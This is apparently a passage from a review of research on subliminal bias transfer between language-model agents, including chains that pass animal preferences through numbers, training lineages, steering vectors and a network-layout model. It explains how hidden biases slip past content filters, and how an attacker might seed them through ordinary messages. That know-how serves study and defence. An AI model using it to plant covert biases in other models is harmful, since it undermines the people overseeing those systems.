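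Talking about numbers can evidently also lower an animal's rate. Agent 5's rate was above the base rate for only eight of the ten animals, even though the chosen numbers led to rates at least as high, on average, as random numbers did for all ten. An experimenter who compared only with the base rate would overestimate the spread for some animals and miss it for others.

### The best of ten numbers

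Besides the averages, Weckbecker and colleagues report the result for the best-performing of the ten chosen numbers. Their summary of the chain uses this result, which was up to seven times the random rate at Agent 5. This comparison is uneven because it sets the best of ten chosen numbers against the average of ten random ones, rather than against the best random one.

Suppose, for example, that the chosen numbers have no special effect, but measured rates typically vary from one number to another by a factor of two in either direction. Selection alone would then make the best of ten a little over twice the average of another ten. At Agent 5, the rates with the best number for each of the panda, penguin, elephant and dolphin were between 1.3 and 2.1 times the random average. With factor-of-two variation, selection could produce all four figures even if the numbers had no effect.

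For the kangaroo at Agent 5, the published scores are 7.2 for the best number and 1.8 for the average of all ten. The other nine therefore averaged (18 − 7.2) ÷ 9, or 1.2.

| Animal, at Agent 5 | Best number | Average of all ten | Average of the other nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 7.2 | 1.8 | 1.2 |
| Lion | 6.3 | 2.1 | 1.6 |
| Orangutan | 5.5 | 1.3 | 0.8 |
| Chimpanzee | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
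| Giraffe | 3.7 | 1.3 | 1.0 |

For the kangaroo, orangutan and giraffe, a single number accounts for most or all of the increase. The lion and chimpanzee results look more robust, since their other nine numbers still averaged well above 1. A few numbers may have a real effect that survives five hops, while most don't. This would be easy to check by running new conversations with the highest-scoring numbers and counting only the new answers, because selection can inflate a number's score only in the data used to select it.

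### Whether anything is left at Agent 5

Weckbecker and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U test to decide whether a difference could be due to chance. The test ranks the twenty rates for an animal (ten from chosen numbers and ten from random ones) and measures whether the rates from chosen numbers rank higher than chance would explain. Because it uses only the ranking, one extreme rate can't produce a significant result by itself.

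For Agents 0, 1 and 2, the chosen numbers ranked significantly higher in 29 of the 30 combinations of animal and agent. The bias therefore reached Agent 2 for nearly every animal, which is the best-supported result in the paper. It reached Agent 3 for six of the ten animals, Agent 4 for five and Agent 5 for three.

Three out of ten may sound like a failure. But the test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, so ten tests with no real effect would yield half a significant result on average. If the ten tests were independent, the probability of three or more false alarms would be

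1 − (0.95¹⁰ + 10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹ + 45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) ≈ 0.01

The tests are probably not quite independent. An answer usually names one animal, so a conversation with more answers naming the lion will have fewer naming other animals. If the researchers used the same ten random numbers for all the animals, a few odd control conversations would also affect several tests at once. The figure of 0.01 is therefore somewhat optimistic.

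The averages agree with the tests. Nine of the ten at Agent 5 are above 1, and the penguin's rounds to 1.0. If chosen and random numbers were interchangeable, all nine would be above 1 only about once in 500 tries (with the same caveat about independence). Together, the tests and averages make it very likely that some bias reached the last agent, though the data can't confirm it for most of the animals individually.

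The filter on animal names leaves another doubt about the size of the effect at this distance. It removed conversations containing the word "lion", but presumably not those that only mentioned manes or the savannah. Each animal had 200 conversations, 20 for each of ten numbers. If an agent hinted at lions in this way in just one of them, and Agent 5 then answered "lion" a fifth of the time, that conversation would raise the average by 0.1 percentage points, about as much as the whole difference between chosen and random numbers. It would barely affect the ranking of the numbers, though, so the doubt applies to the averages and not to the significance tests.

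### Slow decay or a plateau

Weckbecker and colleagues describe the bias as "weakening but persisting". If it keeps weakening along a longer chain, distance eventually protects the agents at the far end, but if it levels off above zero, adding more distance stops helping.

One way to measure the decay is to take the logarithm of the ratio, which is 0 when there is no effect. For the lion, it falls from 1.84 at Agent 1 (a ratio of 6.3) to 0.74 at Agent 5 (a ratio of 2.1). About 40% of the effect is left after four hops, so each hop keeps about 0.8 of it (0.8⁴ ≈ 0.4). Constant decay at this rate would give ratios of 6.3, 4.4, 3.2, 2.6 and 2.1 from Agent 1 to Agent 5. The actual ratios are 6.3, 5.0, 3.3, 2.0 and 2.1. The fit leaves out Agent 0 because its system prompt makes it a different case.

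But the lion's last two values are almost the same, which would also fit a plateau. The uncertainty is too large to tell whether it is one. From the best number and the average, we can calculate the minimum spread of the ten numbers at Agent 5, which implies a standard error of at least 0.5 on the ratio of 2.1. At Agent 4 the standard error is at least 0.4, so the measured ratio of 2.0 is compatible with a true ratio of 2.6.

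Averaging over all ten animals gives a smoother curve but doesn't settle whether the effect fades out or levels off. The table compares the geometric means with two made-up rules. Under the first, each hop multiplies the logarithm of the ratio by 0.73. Under the second, the ratio levels off at 1.35, and the remaining distance, also measured in logarithms, halves at each hop.

| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Agent 5 | Agent 10 |
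|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 3.1 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.4 | not measured |
| Steady decay | 3.1 | 2.3 | 1.8 | 1.6 | 1.4 | 1.07 |
| Plateau at 1.35 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.35 |

Both rules match the measurements to within 0.1. Six agents are too few to distinguish them because their predictions diverge only beyond the end of the chain. With enough conversations, the difference should be visible by Agent 10.

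In theory, a plateau probably couldn't last forever in a one-way chain, because agents 1 to 5 get the number 613 only from the message they receive. Once an agent leaves it out, later agents can produce it only by coincidence. If 1% of messages lost the number at each hop, 63% of conversations would have lost it after a hundred hops. A loss that slow would be too small to notice over six agents, and it would give a real network of a dozen agents no practical protection against the bias.

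### Whether the bias travels, or only the number

The experiment doesn't show what the phrase "the bias spreads" suggests, that Agent 1 comes to prefer lions and this preference makes Agent 2 prefer them too. Agent 2 might prefer lions just because it has read about 613, as it would if a person or a simple script had written the same message.

Because the weights are unchanged, Agent 1 can influence Agent 2 only through the text it writes, which includes the number and many other choices of wording. The researchers chose the number because it can raise the rate of "lion" by itself. The preference itself would spread only if Agent 1's liking for lions also changed the rest of its message in a way that pushed Agent 2 towards lions. The published results can be explained without this. One could test for it by replacing 613 in Agent 1's message with a random number and checking whether any of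 the effect on Agent 2 remains.

Papadopoulos and colleagues define a mind virus as an idea that makes an agent behave in ways that pass the idea on, and they compare any other changes in the agent's behaviour to the symptoms of a disease. By that definition, the virus in the six-agent chain is the enthusiasm for 613, which each agent passes on because the previous one ordered it to. The preference for lions looks like a symptom, so removing it from one agent would not affect the next.

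The effect declined from Agent 1 to Agent 5. This needs explaining if the agents pass on only the number, because every agent after the first reads a message about 613 and so might be expected to show the same effect. Agents sometimes failed to mention the number, but Weckbecker and colleagues say this was rare, and rare omissions aren't enough to explain the decline for the lion. The lion's excess over the random-number rate fell from 5.3 times that rate at Agent 1 to 1.1 times at Agent 5, so about a fifth remained. For omissions alone to cause that drop, about a third of the conversations that still mentioned the number would have had to lose it at every hop. This assumes that conversations that kept the number kept their full effect, and that the others became like random-number conversations.

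More probably, the number usually stays in the message but the agents write about it less effectively. They may praise it less, or surround it with more text on other subjects. Researchers could largely test this by measuring how often and how warmly each message in the existing conversations mentions the number.

### Truthfulness

Preferences about animals are harmless, so Weckbecker and colleagues also looked for an effect on truthfulness, which matters more. They tested Qwen2.5-7B in a chain of three agents, using TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common false beliefs. In the version they used, each question had one true and one false answer.

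The researchers again searched for numbers by putting them in a model's system prompt and measuring their effect. This time they kept the ten that produced the highest accuracy, which they call truthful, and the ten that produced the lowest, which they call deceitful. After the conversations, they asked all three agents the questions.

| Average accuracy | Agent 0 | Agent 1 | Agent 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
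| "Truthful" numbers | 71.8% | 73.8% | 74.2% |
| "Deceitful" numbers | 70.8% | 73.2% | 73.8% |
| Gap in percentage points | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Gap in questions, out of 684 | 6.8 | 4.1 | 2.7 |

The gap is statistically significant at each agent, with p = 0.0028 at Agent 2, but it is tiny. Two hops from the seed, using a deceitful number instead of a truthful one changes fewer than three answers out of 684. Even the most extreme pair of numbers at Agent 2 produced results only 1.3 points apart, and that comparison has the same weakness as the best-of-ten figures for animals.

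For comparison, the model scored 78.7% with a neutral system prompt and no conversation, and 63.4% with a prompt telling it to be evil. All the scores in the table fall between these two, including those for the truthful numbers. At Agent 2, accuracy was 4.5 points (about 31 questions) below neutral with the truthful numbers, and another 0.4 points lower with the deceitful ones. So only about a twelfth of the total drop depended on which kind of number the agents had discussed.

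The rest of the fall could come from any conversation about a beloved number, or from any irrelevant conversation. Weckbecker and colleagues connect it to earlier evidence from Zur and colleagues that unrelated tokens in a prompt can make a model perform worse. But they did not test agents that had talked about something else, such as the weather, so we can't say how much of the fall has to do with numbers. We can attribute only the gap between the two kinds of number to a hidden bias, not the whole "significant degradation in agent truthfulness" that they report.

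They also measured how much higher a log-probability the model assigned to the true answer than to the false one. The average gap in this difference between truthful and deceitful numbers was 0.48 at Agent 0, 0.22 at Agent 1 and 0.26 at Agent 2, so on this measure the effect did not fade between Agent 1 and Agent 2. A gap of 0.26 multiplies the odds of the true answer by about 1.3. This hardly matters on a typical question, because the average log-probability difference at Agent 2 was around 9, which corresponds to odds of thousands to one. The gap can change the model's answer only on questions where the two answers have nearly equal probability, and there seem to be few of them.

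It isn't clear that these numbers affect truthfulness in general. The researchers chose them by accuracy on TruthfulQA, and the difference of seven questions at Agent 0 could come from a number happening to change the answers to seven particular questions. Choosing the numbers using half of the questions and testing them on the other half would show whether the effect is more general.

### Why Weckbecker and colleagues still consider it a risk

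The researchers acknowledge that the bias entered through a system prompt, which an outside attacker usually can't edit. Because the agents only exchanged messages and had no real job, the researchers call for tests in networks that trade or write software. They call the effect on truthfulness modest, and suggest that agents may be poor at passing on a preference or that the numbers they found may transmit it only weakly. They say the effect of a network's layout still needs study, but they expect networks with a central hub to be especially vulnerable.

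The researchers are concerned because a single seeded agent affected agents that had never seen its system prompt, and each of those could affect others in turn. Since Agents 1 to 5 picked up the bias from ordinary messages, the researchers suspect that an attacker could also introduce it through a message, without access to any system prompt. A filter that looks for the target would find nothing, because the messages never mention it.

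The first of these points is well supported for small models within two hops, where 29 of 30 results were significant. The suspicion about outside attackers is reasonable but untested, because the experiment always began with an agent whose system prompt told it to love the number. The argument about filters holds for a filter that searches for mentions of lions. A filter that searched for agents ordering each other to praise a three-digit number would easily have caught the messages in this experiment, including those about random numbers.

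## Chains of models trained on each other's outputs

An agent trained on a biased agent's outputs keeps the bias after someone deletes the conversation, and its later outputs can be used to train a third model. Most experiments on subliminal learning stop after one student model. In August 2026, *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* still listed the persistence of traits over several rounds of training as a question worth investigating. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) followed one trait, a preference for owls, through ten generations of students.

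### Ten generations of number lists

Vo and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 short exchanges in which every answer mentioned owls. This teacher then continued 30,000 lists of numbers. A filter kept only the outputs made of digits, spaces and punctuation, and a fresh copy of the original model trained on them. That student wrote the lists for the next fresh copy, and so on to generation ten. Only the teacher trained on text about owls. Each student started from the original weights, so the lists were its only link to its predecessor. The researchers ran three such chains, which they call lineages, from teachers that differed only in their random seed.

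They measured the trait in a model's behaviour by asking 20 questions that call for a choice of animal, taking three answers to each, and counting the answers that mentioned owls. The original model mentioned owls in none of 300 answers. They also measured the trait inside the model with an activation probe. The probe uses the average difference between a teacher's hidden states and the original model's as a direction, and measures how far a student has moved along it. For each lineage, they built the direction from the other two teachers, so that no lineage was judged by its own teacher.

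The table pools the three lineages. The generation 5 figures in the second and fourth columns are calculated from the published rates of decay.

| | Answers mentioning owls, usual system prompt | Answers mentioning owls, empty system prompt | Probe reading, usual prompt, as a share of the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 100% | 80% | 1.00 |
| Generation 1 | 55.6% | 1.1% | 0.75 |
| Generation 5 | about 30% | 0.6% | about 0.62 |
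| Generation 10 | 21.1% | 0% | 0.575 |

With the usual prompt, the largest loss comes at the first step, where the training data change from text about owls to lists of numbers. After that, each generation keeps about 90% of the previous one's rate on average. The decay also slows, with 86% kept per generation over the first half of the chain and 93% over the second.

As in the six-agent experiment, the chain is too short to show whether the trait eventually disappears. The probe readings fit a curve that keeps falling, but so slowly that it would still be at 0.45 of the teacher's value after a hundred generations. For the answers, a curve that levels off at 23% fits the ten points slightly better than one that decays to zero. But the rate at generation ten was already below 23%, so that floor deserves little confidence.

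### Whether the trait reaches the first student

These decay rates describe lineages in which the trait got through the first step. Vo and colleagues chose two of the three teachers because most of the number lists those two produced passed the filter. They had fine-tuned eight teachers with the same recipe, and all eight mentioned owls in every answer, but the share of usable lists ranged from 1.5% to 96.5% because some teachers answered requests for numbers with text.

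The worst of the eight left only 444 usable lists, and its lineage did not pass on the preference. The researchers tested whether the small amount of data was the cause by training students on sets of 444 lists from a successful teacher. These students mentioned owls in 3.9% of answers, compared with 36.7% for a student trained on all of that teacher's lists and 2.5% for the original model. A few hundred lists were evidently too few to pass on the preference. These rates aren't comparable with those in the table because this test used different questions.

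Whether a student picks up the preference depends on more than the number of lists it is trained on. After filtering, 4,467 lists remained from a teacher fine-tuned with a larger add-on to its weights. A student trained on them mentioned owls in one of 60 answers (about 2%), compared with 15% after training on the same number of lists from the successful teacher. The unsuccessful teacher had mentioned owls in most of its raw outputs, so perhaps the filter removed the outputs in which the preference was strongest. With so few teachers, we can't estimate how often a randomly chosen one would pass on its preference.

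### Silenced expression

"Silenced expression" refers to the third column of the table. When the researchers replaced Qwen's default system prompt with an empty one, the students at generation ten never mentioned owls, but the probe still gave a positive reading on all 20 questions, at about 0.27 of the teacher's. The probe's reading was close to zero for a lineage that began with an untreated model.

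The researchers then measured the average difference in hidden states between a generation-ten student and the original model under the default prompt, and added it to the original model's hidden states as it generated answers. This made the original model mention owls in 18.9% of answers under the empty prompt, where the student mentioned none. The same procedure with the untreated lineage had no effect.

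The experiment shows that the student's training produced a change that can cause the preference. It's weaker evidence that the student has a complete preference for owls under the empty prompt and that something blocks it. The added difference was nearly as large as the hidden state itself, whereas the students' own shift was only 30% as large under the empty prompt as under the default one, which might be too small to change an answer. The low rate of owl answers under the empty prompt also didn't develop over the generations, since the first student mentioned owls in only 1.1% of its answers there.

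Nief and colleagues found a likely reason for the dependence on the prompt. They switched a student's fine-tuning on and off at individual words of its input. Most of the learned preference remained when the fine-tuning was active only at the word "Qwen" in the system prompt, and very little remained when it was active everywhere else. The preference seems to have become tied to text that was present throughout the student's training. In one test, a student trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT named the wolf in 97.9% of answers under that prompt and 0.9% under Qwen's. An operator who tests an agent under one system prompt and deploys it under another could therefore miss such a bias.

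### A generation compared with a hop

The training chain is most comparable with the six-agent experiment when both are measured from the first recipient to four steps later. Over those steps, the excess of lion answers over the random-number control fell to about a fifth of its value at Agent 1, and the rate for owls in the training chain fell to a little over half of its value at generation 1. The rates themselves differ much more than these declines. About one answer in five mentioned owls at generation ten, while at most one in 450 named the lion at Agent 5.

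A generation involves far more exposure than a hop. A hop is one message, which the next agent reads once. Each first student in the three lineages went through about 20,000 to 29,000 lists twice in training. *Why Subliminal Learning Needs So Much Data* (2026) notes that demonstrations usually need tens of thousands of examples. A slight tendency that would be invisible in one list can add up over thousands of them.

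The agents that discussed 613 may have relayed only the number, with each agent's preference for lions as a side effect. Models trained on each other's outputs have no such number to relay. Each student writes new lists from its own altered weights, and the next student can acquire the preference only if those weights still contain some of it. These chains are therefore better evidence that a bias itself can pass from one model to the next.

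A bias that decays more slowly per step through training than through conversation may still take longer to spread, because agents can exchange thousands of messages between one round of training and the next. It might cross a network in minutes through conversation but take months through training.

### Whether repeated training can strengthen a trait

The owl preference weakened at each stage, but every student also started again from the original model. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether restarting matters, using seven traits that are visible in the training text, such as sycophancy, superstitious optimism and a mystical tone they call "bliss". Their experiment shows what repeated training can do to a trait, but not how a hidden signal would behave, because the influence was overt.

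When each cycle restarted from the initial model, the traits mostly held steady or decayed. With enough data, the mystical tone lasted for at least 20 cycles without growing. A trait grew substantially in only 12 of the 270 runs where the models trained on free-form documents. Growth also depended on small details. In one setting, superstitious optimism grew when the first model had trained on 24 examples, but fell almost to zero when it had trained on 26.

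When training continued from the latest model instead of restarting, traits reliably grew over the cycles, in some runs to an extreme. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model to favour one answer in a pair over another. The favoured answer came from the latest model and the other from the initial one. When each DPO cycle restarted from the initial model, the growth mostly disappeared.

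The only evidence on continued training with a hidden signal covers two rounds. In an experiment by Magistrali and colleagues, a judge passed on a preference for an animal to students by choosing between number lists. The researchers then trained the students for a second round. They compared students trained on the judge's choices with students trained on the same choices reversed. The table gives the difference between these two groups in preference for the judge's animal.

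| Judge's animal | Ordinary fine-tuning, round 1 | Round 2 | DPO, round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1.22 | 1.92 | 13.34 | 8.24 |
| Lion | 2.26 | 3.72 | 13.24 | 9.58 |
| Panda | 1.35 | 1.92 | 1.36 | 0.18 |

They write in their abstract that the signal grows stronger over repeated rounds, but it did so only with ordinary fine-tuning. Even then, the gap for cats widened only because of the reversed students, whose preference for cats fell after the second round. With DPO, the gap shrank for all three animals. These results don't show the steady growth that Roe and colleagues saw with visible traits, though two rounds are too few to rule it out.

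### Divergence tokens

A student can learn a preference from number lists only if the lists differ in some way from those of an unbiased teacher. Simon Schrodi and colleagues, in work presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, found much of the difference in "divergence tokens", the positions in a text where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens. After "412, 5", for example, a teacher that prefers owls might choose 3 and one that prefers cats might choose 7.

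*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) reports that training on divergence tokens alone preserved the transfer, and that leaving them out weakened it. Nief and colleagues describe the second result more strongly, saying that leaving these tokens out eliminated the transfer. Divergence tokens can be rare. *Imprinting* (2026) compared the written responses of two teachers, one that avoided harm and one that accepted it, and found that about 2% of positions were divergence tokens.

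Divergence depends on the preceding text, which may be why rearranging the numbers in a list removes much of the signal. It may also explain why less of the preference got through when Schrodi and colleagues reworded the student's task prompt so that it no longer matched the teacher's. A 3 that reflects the preference after one request for numbers may not reflect it after another. In a network, an agent's message often ends up in a training set without the exact prompt that produced it, which should make transfer less likely.

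### Steering vectors

Divergence tokens show where the signal is, but not why a student that imitates certain digits should come to like owls. Blank and colleagues explain this with steering vectors, which are fixed directions that change a model's behaviour when added to its hidden states. They propose that an owl prompt acts on the teacher much like a steering vector, and that the student learns a similar vector from the lists.

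They calculated the teacher's vector by averaging the difference in its hidden states with and without the animal prompt. The student's vector is the average change that fine-tuning made to its hidden states. Four experiments tested whether these vectors carry the preference:

- When they removed the vector from the teacher but left the animal prompt in place, its lists passed on almost none of the preference.
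- When they added the vector to a model with no animal prompt, its lists did pass on the preference.
- When they added the student's vector to the original model, that model showed the preference without any fine-tuning.
- When they reset the student's hidden states along its vector to the original model's values, more than half of the preference disappeared.

The last result leaves room for other mechanisms, and Blank and colleagues don't claim that the vector explains everything.

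The same vector makes a model more likely to mention owls and changes which digits it chooses, in ways that depend on the model's weights. The filter removes any mention of owls but leaves the digits. If the simplest way for the student to imitate those digits is to adopt the whole vector, it also acquires the preference for owls. This may explain why learning a prompt's effect on numbers would also teach its effect on answers to questions about animals, which the proof by Hu and colleagues left open. A model with different weights would need a different change to produce the same digits, so it would not acquire the preference in this way.

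The account also predicts which traits can pass to a student. For 16 animals, Blank and colleagues measured how often a model named the animal when they added its vector directly, and how often a student named it after training. The two rates had a rank correlation of 0.75 in Qwen2.5-7B. Neither method worked for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes or frogs. For peacocks, the vector worked, and the student learned the preference after ten passes through the data, though not after two. Even random vectors passed from teacher to student, but the student's behaviour changed only when the vector had a meaning in the model.

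### The dispute over LoRA

In June 2026, Blank and colleagues, like Nief and colleagues, reported that subliminal learning worked only with LoRA. LoRA trains an addition to the model's weights, and the size of that addition depends on its rank, the number of independent directions in which it can change each weight matrix. Nief and colleagues found that transfer was strongest at a middle rank, such as 8 for cats and 64 for eagles, and concluded that the effect was a product of LoRA.

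Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, traced the pattern to the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights. Nief and colleagues had used one rate for every rank, but low ranks need a much higher one. When Feng and colleagues tuned the rate for each rank, the teacher's bias transferred most strongly at the lowest ranks. A student trained on 25,800 lists from a teacher biased toward cats named the cat in 87% of answers at rank 1, compared with 3% when they trained all the weights.

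With 500,000 lists, students picked up the preference strongly at every rank tested, and also when all the weights were trained. Repeating the same lists did not have the same effect. After 40 passes through 10,000 lists, high-rank students still showed less of the preference than after two passes through 25,800. Plain gradient descent, which Blank and colleagues had also found ineffective, worked with 100,000 different lists.

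Feng and colleagues attribute this to how freely training can change the model. A student with many adjustable weights and few examples can memorise each list. If it has fewer adjustable weights, or too many lists to memorise, it needs one simple change that fits them all, and a preference may be such a change. In support of this, a rank-256 student penalised for large weight changes acquired the preference about as strongly as a rank-8 student with no penalty.

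This largely settles the dispute over whether LoRA is necessary. But for each setting, Feng and colleagues reported results at the learning rate that produced the strongest transfer while the student still wrote sensible text, so their figures show how strong the effect can be, not what a developer would get by default. An operator who fine-tunes an agent on ten thousand of another agent's outputs may be more likely to transfer a bias by using low-rank LoRA than by training all the weights.

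### Differences between models and traits

In September 2026, van der Weijden and colleagues reported that the same training recipe produced strong transfer in Qwen2.5-7B, less in Gemma3-4B and almost none in Ministral-8B. Preferences for politicians transferred more strongly than preferences for animals. Lists of numbers transferred them more strongly than sequences of chess moves, though chess moves also had some effect.

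Qwen students of teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than control students did. Restricting the number lists to single digits strengthened transfer in most cases, although the researchers had expected the smaller choice of numbers to limit the signal.

Ministral's resistance may not make it a safe choice for network operators. Van der Weijden and colleagues used rank-8 LoRA with the same learning rate for all three models. The LoRA dispute began with a comparison at a single learning rate, so a different rate or more data might produce an effect in Ministral too.

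### Transfer through ordinary prose

Agents mostly exchange prose, so lists of numbers poorly represent what would end up in their training data. In *You Didn't Have to Say it like That*, Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) had a teacher model with a favourite animal paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects, such as microscopes. They kept only paraphrases that a second model scored above 0.95 out of 1 for faithfulness and that contained no words linked to the animal. The teacher and student were both GPT-4.1 nano.

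Training on 10,000 of these paraphrases raised the student's preference for dolphins by 19.1 percentage points and for eagles by 11.1, compared with training on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. The effects for elephants and wolves were between 2 and 3 points. The 3.6-point rise for owls was not statistically significant.

The meaning of the sentences made little difference. When a dolphin-loving teacher paraphrased statements hostile to dolphins, the student's liking for dolphins still rose by 18.1 points. A neutral teacher's paraphrases of the same statements had no significant effect, so repeated mentions of dolphins can't explain the rise.

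This is consistent with the finding that rewording weakens transfer. Schrodi and colleagues reworded the request, so the student trained with a different prompt from the one the teacher had answered. Gisler and colleagues used the same request for both, and the teacher's output was itself the reworded text. An agent that summarises or rewrites documents produces text much like that teacher's output. If a developer trains another copy of the model on this text, checking that each summary is accurate would not remove the bias.

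### Transfer between model families

When Feng and colleagues used number lists to pass a preference between different models, the transfer was weak. Preferences seem to transfer more easily through ordinary text. In an experiment by Andrew Draganov and colleagues, known as phantom transfer, a teacher model told to favour something, such as the United Kingdom, answered everyday questions. A filter and a judging model removed the answers that seemed to reveal the preference, but students from other model families trained on the remaining answers still acquired it.

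Later work, which Feng and colleagues review, found that the filtered answers still contained subtle traces of the preference, and that people and judge models could often identify it by reading the data. If those traces explain the transfer between model families, the transfer isn't subliminal in the strict sense, because the text is related in meaning to the target. The transfer still matters in practice, because the traces passed a filter whose judge knew the preference.

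Hu and colleagues report that a method called logit-linear selection passes a trait to different student models even though the biased model writes none of the training data. The researchers start with an existing collection of paired answers, one preferred and one rejected, and keep the pairs in which a biasing prompt most increases the model's leaning towards the preferred answer. They then train the students on those pairs. One possible reason the trait passes, which Vo and colleagues attribute to the method's inventors, is that different models represent words more similarly than they represent numbers. A mixed network might therefore be well protected against biased number lists but poorly protected against biased selections of prose.

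### Learning from a judge's scores

The scoring route, which Kim and Choi tested in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, needs no text from a biased model. They ran all 48 combinations of two student models, two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of text and six pairs of animals. They excluded two combinations because the student followed the required format in fewer than half of its first attempts. Of the remaining 46, 17 showed a reliable drift towards the judge's animal, and one more narrowly missed the threshold, a false-discovery rate of 5%.

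For a small training step, the effect on the student is approximately

change in preference ≈ learning rate × sum over attempts of (A × k)

where A is how far the judge scored an attempt above or below the others in its group. The quantity k describes the student. It is positive if making that attempt more likely goes together with a stronger preference for the first animal of the pair over the second. The judge's bias moves the student only if it raises A for attempts with a positive k more than for the rest. Kim and Choi divide the process into four stages, any of which can fail:

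1. **Emission:** the judge's favourite animal affects its scores. This happened in 45 of the 46 cells. Judges tended to favour invented words that shared letters with their animal's name, or numbers of a certain size.
2. **Absorption:** the attempts that the judge favours are ones that would move this particular student towards the animal.
3. **Transfer:** the small pushes add up over 80 training steps instead of cancelling out as the student changes.
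4. **Behaviour:** the shift reaches the words that the student would use in an actual answer.

Kim and Choi removed the drift in two cells with a control that rewarded the student for each attempt with the average of the scores from both judges in a pair. The students still changed as much overall as they had without the control, so it had not simply stopped them from learning.

A judge's favourite animal also affected its scores when the judge came from the other model family or was a larger model from either family. But these judges favoured different attempts from the ones the student's own model favoured, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer of the preference to the student. This fits the view that the signal depends on the student's particular weights.

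Transfer was weakest at the last stage, where the animals that students named in sampled answers shifted in only two cells. Neither shift is statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. In another 12 cells, the judges had a disposition such as liking rude or harsh answers. Six of these cells showed reliable transfer at the end of training, but in two of the six the student moved away from the judge's disposition. Where the student's implied choice of answers moved toward the judge's disposition, it shifted by at most one percentage point.

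The scoring method also limits how far the result applies to agents in use. The judge scored the student's text by the log-probability it gave that text, whereas a judging agent in a network would more often write a grade or pick a winner. Magistrali and colleagues tried a judge that stated its choice, with a system prompt as the only source of its bias, but the preference did not transfer as intended. For the three animals, students trained on the judge's choices preferred its animal more than students trained on the reversed choices did on only 0%, 12% and 34% of questions. If there were no effect, the figure would be about 50%.

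### Which networks contain these routes

Exchanging messages doesn't change an agent's weights, so these routes exist in a network only if someone trains its agents. The text route exists when a developer fine-tunes a cheap agent on the logs of an expensive one, or trains a new version of an agent on what the old version wrote. The scoring route requires an agent whose judgements serve as rewards for training other agents. A reviewer that only comments on another agent's code doesn't create this route unless a developer later trains on those comments or verdicts.

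The agents' visible traits built up under continued preference training, but restarting from a clean model at each update limited their growth.

All the repeated experiments used chains with one model at each stage. In the owl lineages, each student also trained only on its predecessor's lists. In a network, training data would come from many agents, most of them perhaps unbiased, and some agents would later train on text they had influenced. Vo and colleagues leave open whether mixing sources would dilute a trait, interfere with it or reinforce it. Their students failed to learn from 444 lists, which suggests that a small contribution might have no effect, but the researchers didn't test a few biased lists mixed with many ordinary ones.

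## What the shape of the network does

Researchers have tested the spread of subliminal bias in only two layouts, the one-way and two-way chains of the six-agent experiment. Working networks often have other layouts, such as a coordinator that all the other agents report to or a shared channel that every agent reads. Almost all the evidence on these layouts comes from studies of overt influence, where agents can see the wrong answer or the opinion that is spreading. A simple model helps show which of those findings could also apply to a hidden bias.

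### An averaging model

Give each agent a bias x between 0 and 1. The seeded agent stays at 1, and the others start at 0. In every round, each of the others averages the biases of the agents it hears and keeps a share r of the result:

x_i(t+1) = r Σ_j w_ij x_j(t)

Here w_ij is the weight that agent i gives to agent j, and each agent's weights add up to 1. The model and the value r = 0.8 used below are only illustrations. From Agent 1 onwards, each hop in the six-agent chain kept about 0.8 of the lion effect on a logarithmic scale, but only about two thirds of the excess over the random-number rate. The table shows where six agents settle if each gives equal weight to every agent it hears from.

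| Layout | Final bias of the other five agents | Their average |
|---|---|---|
| One-way chain, first agent seeded | 0.80, 0.64, 0.51, 0.41, 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Hub and spokes, hub seeded | 0.80 at every spoke | 0.80 |
| Hub and spokes, one spoke seeded | 0.33 at the hub, 0.26 at the other spokes | 0.28 |
| Fully connected | 0.44 each | 0.44 |

In the chain, each agent receives input only from the one before it, so the bias shrinks by a fifth at every hop. When the hub of a star is seeded, each spoke receives input only from the hub, so its bias is 0.8, the same as that of the first agent after the seeded one in the chain. When a spoke is seeded instead, the hub receives input from that spoke and four others. Those four settle at 0.8 times the hub's bias h, so h = 0.8 × (1 + 4 × 0.8h) ÷ 5, which gives h ≈ 0.33. In the fully connected network, each unseeded agent receives input from the seeded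 agent and four other unseeded ones. If x is the bias of each unseeded agent, then x = 0.8 × (1 + 4x) ÷ 5, which gives x ≈ 0.44.

In the fully connected network, every other agent is one hop from the seeded agent, but each ends up with only about half the bias of the first agent in the chain. Four of the five messages that each agent reads come from unseeded agents, which dilutes the bias. It is only 0.16 after one round, then nearly triples with repeated exposure because the agents also pick up a little of the bias from each other.

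Dilution increases as a network grows. With 50 agents, one of them seeded, the fully connected network settles at 0.08, while the spokes around a seeded hub still reach 0.80.

If r = 1, so that nothing is lost at a hop, every layout in the table ends in full adoption, because the seeded agent never changes and nothing pulls the others back towards 0. The layout then affects only the speed. In the fully connected network of six, the remaining distance to 1 shrinks by a fifth each round, so the bias reaches 0.89 after ten rounds. At r = 0.95, the unseeded agents in the fully connected network settle at only 0.79, and the last agent in the chain at 0.77. A small error in measuring r could therefore matter more than the choice between these two layouts.

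The two-way chain is a weak test of dilution. Agents 1 to 4 each read a reply from an agent further from the seed. If they gave that reply the same weight as the original message, the model predicts that their bias would be 18% to 26% lower than in the one-way chain. Weckbecker and colleagues found no significant difference, but they could easily have missed one of this size.

Dilution might not work like averaging for a carrier such as 613. An agent that reads one message praising the number and four about something else might be as biased as if it had read only the message of praise, or it might ignore the number and never pass it on. No one has measured which is closer to the truth.

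### Errors in dense and sparse networks

In their preprint, Weckbecker and colleagues cite the same study for two opposite claims. They write in their review of earlier work that densely connected networks tend to spread errors less, but in their methods section they write that errors are less likely to spread in sparser networks. The study supports the second claim.

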